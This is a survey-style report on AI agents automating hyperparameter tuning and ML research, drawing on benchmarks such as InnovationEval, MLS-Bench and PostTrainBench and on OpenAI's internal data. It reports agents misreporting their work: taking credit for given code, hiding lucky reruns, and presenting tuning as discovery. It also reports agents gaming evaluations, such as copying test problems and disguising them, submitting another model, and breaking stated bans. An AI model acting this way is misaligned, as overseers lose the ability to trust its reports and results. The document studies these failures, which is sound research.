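The genuine part of the gain came from progressive resizing. Training starts on images reduced from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, moves to 28 × 28 and finishes at full size. Smaller images contain less information, so the run needs slightly more passes over the data, but the early passes take much less compute. The technique is common in speed contests on ImageNet, but no public CIFAR-10 entry had used it. Four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of it, so the discovery was probably not luck. Opus 4.8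 had also listed the idea but never tested it, on the mistaken assumption that a known script already used it.

Fable 5's own descriptions of these results were only partly reliable. In its working notes it used the word "genuine" only for real speed-ups, so it could apparently tell the two kinds of change apart. But in one of its final reports it took credit for parts of the script it had been given, and described progress from a starting time of about 12 seconds, although its measured starting time was about 2.2 seconds.

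### Reruns that catch lucky results

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, required a new training method instead of a faster script. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's pre-training. The test compared their results with a recent human method that neither AI model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

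GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique also slowed training considerably, and at equal training time it achieved 15% of that gain. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from methods already available to it. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. By the calculation above, the best of ten such runs looks 1.5σ better than it should. The agents' transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out altogether. (In separate tests of software tasks, METR (2026) detected cheating by this model more often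 than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent program.)

Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Individual sentences were mostly accurate, so a reader who checked only those could still have concluded that the methods were new and effective.

Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reimplementation of the method that was not labelled as one in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor results. InnovationEval has used only one human method so far, so the 15% is a rough indication of how well agents invent.

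### Separating a new method from tuning

An agent can raise its score by tuning and describe the result as a new method. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, designed 140 research tasks to prevent this. Each task allows changes to one component, such as the optimiser or the loss function, and works as follows:

1. The agent cannot change settings that all methods share, such as the number of epochs, beyond fixed limits. It may choose settings that belong to the method itself, such as the learning-rate schedule in an optimiser task.
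2. The evaluator rejects models with too many weights, because a larger model often scores better whatever the method.
3. At least three human methods serve as baselines. Each must reach its published performance inside the same code, which guards against weak baselines.
4. The agent's method must work in at least three settings, for example on different datasets or model sizes.

The final score is the geometric mean over the settings, so one good result cannot easily make up for a bad one. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33.

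In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the best human baselines averaged 42.6 points out of 100, compared with 36.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best of the five models tested on all the tasks. When asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method, the three weaker models did better and the two stronger ones scored about the same. Experts who read the submissions found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to run a hyperparameter search and present it as a discovery. All five models are much older than Fable 5.

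These rules may be somewhat hard on new methods. An agent could test its proposal only three times, which is very few for tuning anything, while the human baselines came with settings their inventors had already tuned, the reverse of the weak-baseline problem. Limits on batch size could also penalise an optimiser that needs a different size, though allowing method-specific settings to vary reduces this problem.

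In an additional experiment, two automatic search systems received scores from only two of three settings. As they searched, they maintained or raised those scores while performance on the hidden third setting declined, so they were overfitting to the first two. Rerunning those two settings with new random seeds would not have revealed the decline.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses a more direct control, in which the same agent searches with the same budget but may change only hyperparameters. If the unrestricted agent does no better, its other changes added nothing. The study also ran the whole search four times with Opus 4.6 on each of six benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering were similar every time, but on one benchmark a large gain depended on reformulating the training objective, and the agent found that idea in only two of the four searches.

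### Checking an agent's report

An agent's report of its own tuning is a reasonable source of candidates to test, but weak evidence of how large a gain is. The best score means little without the number of trials and reruns behind it, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported neither number. An independent check would rerun the old and new scripts on fresh seeds, with a timer and test data that the agent cannot alter. To show that a new method is better, the check would also need to give the old method as many tuning trials as the new one had.

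Agents can do much of this checking themselves when the rules require it. Under the eight-run rule, many of Prime Intellect's agents measured the seed noise without being told to. In InnovationEval, by contrast, agents could benefit from lucky reruns, and they used them. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), a position paper, argues that an agent should guide its search with a score that takes little compute, but that a result should count as a discovery only if it passes a protected test the agent cannot optimise.

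*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a complementary safeguard in a system for robot navigation research. For every experiment, the system stores the agent's prediction and the outcome in a fixed-format record that cannot be changed later. A reader can then count the failures, and the agent cannot pass off a surprising result as what it expected.

The time needed to check a gain depends mostly on the length of a trial. Confirming a gain of 1σ takes 32 runs, which is under three hours for Karpathy's small model. On Amazon's larger book recommender, where one trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, the same check would take 12 to 25 days on those machines. Engineers would probably settle for a few reruns and accept only large gains. A laboratory cannot repeat its largest pre-training run even once, so it has to check the agent's reported gains on smaller models and hope that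 they hold at full scale.

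## What automated tuning removes from engineers' work

Besides choosing hyperparameter values, someone has to choose the metric, decide which settings may vary and how far, launch and watch the training runs, deal with crashes, read the results and decide when to stop. Search algorithms choose the values but can do little of the other work. Agents have since taken over much of the work around the runs, but people still choose the metric and mostly decide how much a result matters.

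| Task | Search algorithms | Agents in late 2026 | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the metric | No | Rarely well | Nearly all of it |
| Choosing what to vary, and how far | No | Yes, if they may edit the code | Limits, such as a fixed training time |
| Choosing values | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Launching runs | Yes, after an engineer connects them to the machines | Yes | Providing machines and a budget |
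| Watching runs | Only to stop weak trials | Mostly | Standing by during expensive runs |
| Recovering from crashes | Record the failure and move on | Often repair the cause | Failures that agents cannot repair |
| Reading results | Rank them | Partly | Judging whether a gain is real and useful |
| Deciding when to stop | By a preset rule | Unreliably | Setting the budget, redirecting the search |

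### Tuning before agents

In 2020 Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Most of those who ran experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, usually by hand or with grid search. Few had used Bayesian optimisation, although it had been well known since 2012.

One likely reason is that a search algorithm saved them little work. An engineer still had to write down the search space, connect the algorithm to the training script and interpret the results. The algorithm removed the step of choosing the next value, which may take an experienced person only a minute.

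Google reduced the set-up work with Vizier, the internal tuning service it described in 2017. An engineer listed the hyperparameters, their ranges and the quantity to optimise, then wrote a few lines of code to request a configuration, train the model and return the score. Vizier stored the trials, chose new ones and could stop those that lagged behind. It needed no other information about the system being tuned, so Google's staff could also use it to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with Vizier choosing the quantities and people baking and tasting the results.

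Even with such a service, tuning took a lot of human attention. In the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), Google's researchers complained of "toil and guesswork". They advised engineers to work in rounds, each designed to answer one narrow question. If the question is whether a deeper network helps, depth is a "scientific" hyperparameter. Learning rate might be a "nuisance" hyperparameter, which the engineer has to retune at each depth to make the comparison fair. Other settings stay fixed for that round.

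An algorithm then runs the trials, and the engineer studies them. If the best trials lie at the edge of a range, the range was probably too narrow. The training curves may show instability or overfitting. The engineer also has to decide whether a small gain justifies a more complicated model. The guide recommends Bayesian optimisation mainly for the end of the process, once engineers have found a good search space.

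Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* about which parts of their work AI might take over. They thought debugging, writing prototype code and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than analysing results and choosing research directions. Monitoring is repetitive and takes a lot of time, though it may require high reliability. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic it is to plan experiments in detail, which is much of what an engineer does between rounds of tuning.

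All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Two predicted that by then agents would carry out experiments from a description in ordinary language. By contrast, one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Nineteen months after the interviews appeared, Karpathy's agent was running experiments from a text file of instructions, so the two participants' prediction came true early, at least for small models.

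### Launching, watching and repairing runs

When a run crashes, a search algorithm such as TPE can record the crash as a bad result and try another configuration, but if the cause is a bug in the script, the next trial will probably crash too. An agent can read the error message, correct the script and start again. Amazon's repair agent also corrected scripts before they ran.

Agents seem to have taken over some of this work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes several teams that used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This evidence is indirect, but the declines are hard to explain unless agents were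 solving many of the problems.

OpenAI also sorted the text its researchers' agents produced into types of work. In January 2026 most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text.

Anthropic has described a similar division of work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer no longer has to find the fault but still decides whether to deploy the repair.

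### Choosing the goal and reading the results

An agent that edits code removes the need to write a search space, and it can find settings that people overlooked, such as the attention windows Karpathy forgot to tune. Engineers still need a good metric, because an agent may exploit a flawed one, as Amazon's agent did when it grouped books.

Current models are also poor at designing such measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included open-ended tasks in METR's tests of public models, one of which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a general evaluation is harder than choosing a validation loss for a small language model, where the standard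 choice is usually good enough. This finding matters more for a laboratory that wants to tune for something vague, such as helpfulness.

Reading results also requires judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Automated tuning ranks the trials, but somebody still has to notice when a gain is within the noise or when two settings interact. The best agents in the speedrun did both, though the rules forced them to repeat their runs.

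Agents are unreliable at deciding when to stop. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, one agent stopped too readily and the other got stuck on details, so people sometimes had to step in. A fixed budget ensures that the search ends, but it may end too early or too late.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the research tasks that its staff give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares that agents completed without human intervention:

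| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Both results roughly fit Owen's interviews. Participants expected monitoring to be easier to automate and were unsure about performance engineering, which includes making large systems run efficiently.

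Whether 79% is good enough depends on how much compute a failure wastes. An agent that overlooks a crash in a five-minute trial wastes at most five minutes on one GPU. A fault that goes unnoticed for eight hours on the 384 GPUs that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3 wastes about 3,000 GPU-hours. An engineer could leave short trials entirely to an agent, but would still want an alarm and a person on call for a run as large as SmolLM3's.

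OpenAI's figures are estimates, not test results. For the September report, an AI classifier with access to tools judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Leaving these out probably favours tasks with a clear result, such as a script that either runs or crashes, over open-ended research. The November comparison used an updated method, so the figures from the two reports can't be treated as a single trend.

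In the September data, which covered tasks up to July, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. An engineer who steps in once may still save most of a day, so the share of tasks completed unaided understates how much work agents save. But it also doesn't count the time people lose when an agent fails after several hours.

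OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and this could affect the trend a great deal. Suppose agents complete 80% of clearly specified tasks and 20% of vague ones, and never improve. If 5% of the delegated tasks are clear, the overall success rate is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of clear tasks to 43%, the rate doubles to 46%. Grouping tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because a three-hour task can be clear or vague.

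This is an extreme case, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents more high-level and long tasks over time. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the success rates understate the models' improvement. Better models probably explain a good part of the doubling, but we cannot determine how much from these data.

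The rates are also far below what benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave a length 33 times that in OpenAI's internal data. The gap may be smaller for tuning, because each trial ends with a number, which makes tuning more like a benchmark than most research is.

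### The same task for everyone

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids the problem of changing delegation. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. The speed-up is therefore

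8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Everyone had an AI model, so the 1.8 figure measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one. The advantage over working without AI could be much larger, or different in kind, because an engineer without an agent would have to write and run everything by hand.

The measure also counts only active human work. If a participant let the agent run experiments alone for an hour, that hour would presumably not count, even though the GPU and the language model were both running. A model that works well unsupervised therefore does well by this measure even if the whole job takes just as long. The measure is reasonable for judging how much labour the model saves, but not how soon the faster script is ready.

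The task suited agents because a program can measure a script's running time after every change. METR presents the experiment mainly as a trial of the method. It is reasonable evidence that a better model saves an engineer time on this kind of work, but the factor of 1.8 may not apply to other tuning tasks, let alone research in general.

### What takes the place of the saved work

Some of the saved time goes into writing instructions. An engineer using TPE specifies the ranges to search, while one using an agent writes down the goal and the rules. A vague goal can lead an agent to aim too low, as happened early in Prime Intellect's first experiment. Good instructions spell out much of what an experienced engineer does from habit, such as retuning the learning rate after changing the optimiser, or repeating a run before trusting the result. Unlike manual tuning, instructions can be reused.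 Prime Intellect's second experiment used one set of rules for 18 models.

Engineers spend more of their time checking results when tuning is automated. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. An agent can produce a plausible report of a 20% gain overnight, and an engineer may need most of the next day to find out whether the gain is real. When Fulcrum checked Fable 5's image-classifier script, the repeat runs took only minutes, so most of the effort must have gone into finding the changes that made the timer's readings wrong.

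Scientists outside AI laboratories report a similar shift. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. Neither study is about tuning, where a rerun can settle many questions that would need an expert's opinion in other fields.

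The most visible new cost is compute. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October, according to EconoTimes, the median was $2,400 and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 of AI over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive ones. The figures also cover all research work, not just tuning.

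The training runs cost extra. Agents can start trials at night and at weekends, so the number of trials depends on how many GPUs are free rather than on how many trials an engineer has time to launch. GPUs may already be the limit at OpenAI. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in OpenAI's November charts, experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off while agent use rose steeply. A shortage of GPUs would explain this, but so would agents spending more effort on each experiment.

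OpenAI's researchers apparently think the exchange is worthwhile. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may be less willing to give up colleagues in practice.

Whether an agent saves money on tuning depends mostly on the size of the model. When a trial takes five minutes on one GPU, the engineer's time is the main expense, so an agent that wastes a third of its trials still saves money. Amazon's agent wasted about a third of its trials on the cheaper of its two systems. On the other system, which was far more expensive, one badly chosen trial could easily cost more than the hour of an engineer's time needed to prevent it.

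## Models that configure their own training or their successors'

Claude Fable 5 worked on the NanoGPT speedrun for more than a week without getting any better at speedruns, because it was tuning a different model. People often call such results AI improving itself, but that phrase mixes up three situations:

| What the model configures | Example | Does the tuner itself change? |
|---|---|---|
| An update to its own weights | SEAL | Yes, immediately |
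| The training of another existing model | PostTrainBench | No |
| Part of its successor's training | AlphaEvolve and Gemini | No, but the developer's next model may be better |

Public evidence is most plentiful for AI systems that train another existing model. This takes many of the same skills as self-tuning, but it is not self-tuning.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own updates

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained language models to choose how to update their own weights. They call the method SEAL. Their test of hyperparameters used a model with one billion weights and puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of grids demonstrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, SEAL works as follows:

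1. The model reads the example grids and writes a "self-edit". This gives a learning rate, a number of epochs, whether the loss counts every token or only the answer, and which kinds of extra examples to make, for instance by rotating or resizing the grids.
2. A program makes the extra examples and trains a LoRA update with those settings.
3. The updated model tries the new grid. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
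4. After many self-edits, the program fine-tunes the original model on those that earned a 1, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

In symbols, a self-edit e turns the weights θ into

θ′ = SFT(θ, e)

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given examples. The aim is to maximise the average reward of θ′. TPE and CMA-ES search for the minimum of a fixed function, but here step 4 changes θ and therefore the reward for any given self-edit. A learning rate that suited the old weights may not suit the new ones. Zweiger and colleagues therefore learn only from self-edits that the current model has written and tested. They also tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms, but found the training unstable.

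The model practised on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of those 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before the practice. The model solved none of the puzzles when it had the examples in its prompt but no update. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

That perfect score is not surprising, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings. The human configuration was also the same for every puzzle (two epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001), so the model could do well by learning one good self-edit and repeating it. The experiment shows that a model can learn from rewards which settings suit its own updates, but not that it can adapt them to the task. Picking the best of the 165 practice configurations might have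 worked equally well, but the study did not test this.

People also chose the training settings for step 4, which changes the model permanently, whereas the updates in step 2 are temporary. They set the learning rate to 0.00005 and the number of epochs to eight.

In another experiment, a model with seven billion weights had to learn short passages and then answer questions without seeing them. It wrote its own training text, a list of implications of each passage. Accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 39.7% when the model added implications without any practice at writing them. It reached 46.3% with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, and 47.0% with those the model wrote after practising with SEAL. The model chose only the data, while people tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs by trying lists of values.

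Every reward requires a training run, which took 30 to 45 seconds in the passage experiment. One round of practice needed 750 runs, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The compute needed would rise steeply with larger models or longer updates.

SEAL also forgets earlier material when it is updated repeatedly. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. The reward had depended only on the passage the model was learning at the time. They suggest penalising mistakes on earlier passages or restricting updates to directions that preserve old knowledge, but they tested neither.

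*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) also trains models to configure training, but with much larger tasks. It generates many post-training tasks that an agent can carry out, and uses records of agents working on them as training data. The resulting skill is in the model's weights rather than in the program around it. The model applies this skill to other models, as the agents in PostTrainBench do.

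### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, which has had only pre-training, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the model's score on a single test. The benchmark used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights and seven tests, ranging from school mathematics to health advice. The agents had internet access but received no training code, data or hyperparameters. They could use any method except training on the test questions, changing the evaluation program or submitting a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and any run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

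In one of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short programs. Opus's first attempt used 203,178 examples and was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. A timing test of a few minutes would have prevented this mistake, which took more than half of the ten hours. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size, and Gemma solved 28.7% of the problems. A last attempt with 30,000 examples and two epochs raised this to 37.3%.

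All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on the data and hyperparameters. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, and they did so in a minority of tasks.

In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the official versions, which their developers had post-trained, averaged 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since base models that saw a few worked examples in the prompt scored 18.1% without any training.

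Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.5% before post-training:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.7% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 27.7% | 16.1% | 33.3% |
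| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 58.9% | 70.1% |
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 28.5% | 49.2% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 34.9% | 29.6% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. The best agent in March closed 36%, but that figure covers all four base models, so the two are not strictly comparable. Kimi K3 scored zero on function calling (writing a correct request to a piece of software), the same as the base model. Either the training failed or the checker found a violation.

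The comparison with official versions is uneven in both directions. Developers use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, but they want a model that is good at many things, while an agent in this test has to raise only one score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, a general assistant. Rank and colleagues also count 33% on the science test as a win over Google's 31%, but the test has only 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two percentage points and the two are effectively tied.

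Some agents cheated. In a later batch of runs, the checker raised 23 flags for training on test material, 12 of them for Opus 4.6 across its 84 runs. In one case, Opus copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model after its own attempts had failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on using OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data, then broke it about four and a half hours later. By then, the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

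Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents cheat more, because the highest-scoring agent also had the most violations. The evidence for this is weak, since the second-place agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.6% with no violations.

Anthropic reported in its announcement of Fable 5 that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, had trained a new model with only high-level human input. It said the new model outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Anthropic said it would publish the details later.

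### How much of this is tuning

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, divide the work of fine-tuning between two agents. Their system, built at Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a Researcher that plans experiments and analyses the results, and an Executor that writes the code and runs it on a GPU cluster. The first round includes a grid search over the training hyperparameters. Each later round builds on the earlier experiment with the highest value of

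Q / N + c √(ln N_parent / N)

N is the number of times the search has visited the experiment, Q is the total reward from those visits, and N_parent is the number of visits to the experiment it was developed from. The first term favours experiments that led to good results, the second favours those with few visits, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Unlike Karpathy's loop, TREX can therefore return to an older idea when the current one stops improving.

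TREX improved a model with 1.7 billion weights on all ten tasks in the study, which included writing clinical notes and designing molecules. With Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher, changes to the training scheme brought an improvement about as often (13 of 59, or 22%) as changes to the data (25 of 141, or 18%). With a weaker open model as the Researcher, the rates fell to 12% and 7% respectively.

Ma and colleagues also compare TREX with human experts, who started from different base models. On the molecule task, TREX raised its model's score by 0.498, while the experts gained 0.189 on a model with eight billion weights. A model that starts with a lower score has more room to improve, so these gains don't show who is better at fine-tuning. TREX's results are also the best of up to 20 rounds, which probably inflates them slightly.

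*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a training algorithm instead of just tuning it. An agent receives the code of a published research project and has four hours on one GPU to improve it, using a quick substitute test to measure progress. A program then runs the agent's final code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the result with a test the agent could not access. All ten projects are scored on a common scale, where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0.

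Six AI systems, most of them run at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two fifths of the attempts scored below the original algorithm. But the scale makes successes look small, because a perfect result is often impossible. One submission took a language model with many of its weights removed and lowered its perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. It scored only about 0.42, because a perfect score would require predicting every word with certainty.

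Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed:

| What the submission changed | Submissions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the run goes, such as its length, hyperparameters or saved checkpoints | 141 | 0.126 |
| Also how the model learns, such as its loss function, update rule or data | 122 | 0.226 |

More than half of the agents' submissions were therefore tuning in a broad sense, although the instructions asked for a better algorithm. The difference in scores does not prove that changing the algorithm works better, because the stronger systems changed it more often. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest.

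One project, which trains a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, contributed a lot to the difference. The original algorithm solved 17% of the boards. Some agents raised this to 100% by computing the best move for each position and training the model to copy it. This is sensible, but it works only where a program can already find the best move. Without this project, the averages were 0.128 and 0.182.

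Better tools may help agents go beyond tuning. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which the agent chooses experiments and the software launches them, measures the results and recovers from crashes. The idea is that running and checking experiments becomes the main obstacle as agents get better at proposing them.

### What companies disclose about successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, then tests each version and builds on the best ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That 1% is the best-known figure for a model's contribution to its own family's training. The two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time.

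AlphaEvolve improved the rule for splitting large matrices into blocks that suit the chip. Choosing block sizes is a tuning problem, but it affects how fast the model trains, not what it learns. Engineers can check such a change in minutes by comparing the output and running time with those of the old version, whereas a poor learning rate may not become apparent until weeks into a run.

AI companies also test whether a new model can speed up the training of a small one, and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents released with a model. Data Science Dojo reports that Mythos 5 achieved a 69.61-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, which would cut a one-hour training run to 52 seconds.

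A factor this large probably reflects a slow starting script. Fable 5's real gain was only 7.6% on the CIFAR-10 speed record, which people had already optimised. Engineers have presumably optimised the code for a company's largest training runs at least as carefully. OpenAI's clearest example of a model tuning training, the PowerCool schedule, also comes from a speedrun.

None of these disclosures shows a model choosing the learning rate, batch size or data mixture for training a company's most capable model. OpenAI's agents already work close to such decisions, monitoring training runs and writing research code. An engineer might also accept a model's suggested configuration without outsiders knowing. Companies publish little about how they set up this training, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that models don't make these choices.

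Outsiders cannot easily test how well the strongest models would configure their own training or their successors'. According to Data Science Dojo, Fable 5 passes requests about developing frontier language models to the older Opus 4.8 because Anthropic considers the subject high-risk. Only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5.

People still appear to decide how much compute a frontier run gets, what the model should be good at, and when to start and stop. An agent could probably already propose reasonable hyperparameters by tuning a proxy model and applying a scaling rule. Engineers could check the proposal on medium-sized models, as they would a colleague's, but someone would still have to take responsibility for a very expensive run whose settings might not work at full scale.

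### What a capability score leaves out

Training settings affect a model's behaviour as well as its loss. Reinforcement learning in post-training often maximises a quantity such as

w₁ r₁ + w₂ r₂ − β KL(π, π₀)

Here r₁ might reward correct answers and r₂ might reward refusing dangerous requests, with weights w₁ and w₂. KL(π, π₀) measures how far the model's output probabilities, π, have drifted from those of the starting model, π₀, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The weights, β and the number of epochs are all hyperparameters.

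Suppose that a tuner compares two values of β and sees only the mathematics score:

| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 70% | 72% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 98% | 80% |

The tuner will choose the weak penalty because the second row is not part of the score. This choice requires no harmful goal, and TPE would make it just as an agent would.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of drift. They trained language models to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. As the language models moved away from their starting point, the training reward kept rising, but the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. A tuner using only the training reward would have gone well past the best point.

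Ordinary training settings can have similar effects. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions. The share of harmful test requests that the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it rise further. A tuner that scored settings only on how well the model followed instructions would not have penalised those choices. SEAL's forgetting is a milder example, since the reward didn't measure performance on earlier passages and the model got worse at them.

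A property that the score leaves out can also improve. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a loop that improves the research efficiency of AI agents. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agents gamed the measurement fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent built by human engineers, although the loop never optimised for this. Perhaps the loop kept few such tricks because those that raise the score on one task seldom help on others.

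Developers can add safety metrics to the objective. In the example above, the tuner could maximise the mathematics score plus w times the refusal rate. The strong penalty then scores higher if 18w is greater than 2, or w is above about 0.11. But somebody has to choose w, and if the tuner can change it too, the problem returns. A fixed minimum, such as refusing 95% of dangerous requests, avoids having to choose w. The tuner will then tend to settle just above the minimum, and some configurations whose true refusal rate is below it will pass because of seed noise.

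A safety test can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations, a test with 500 conversations will miss it with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a behaviour occurs in about one in 1,000 conversations, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 conversations per configuration, or 300,000 for a search with 100 trials. The test conversations must also resemble the situations in which the behaviour occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other situations.

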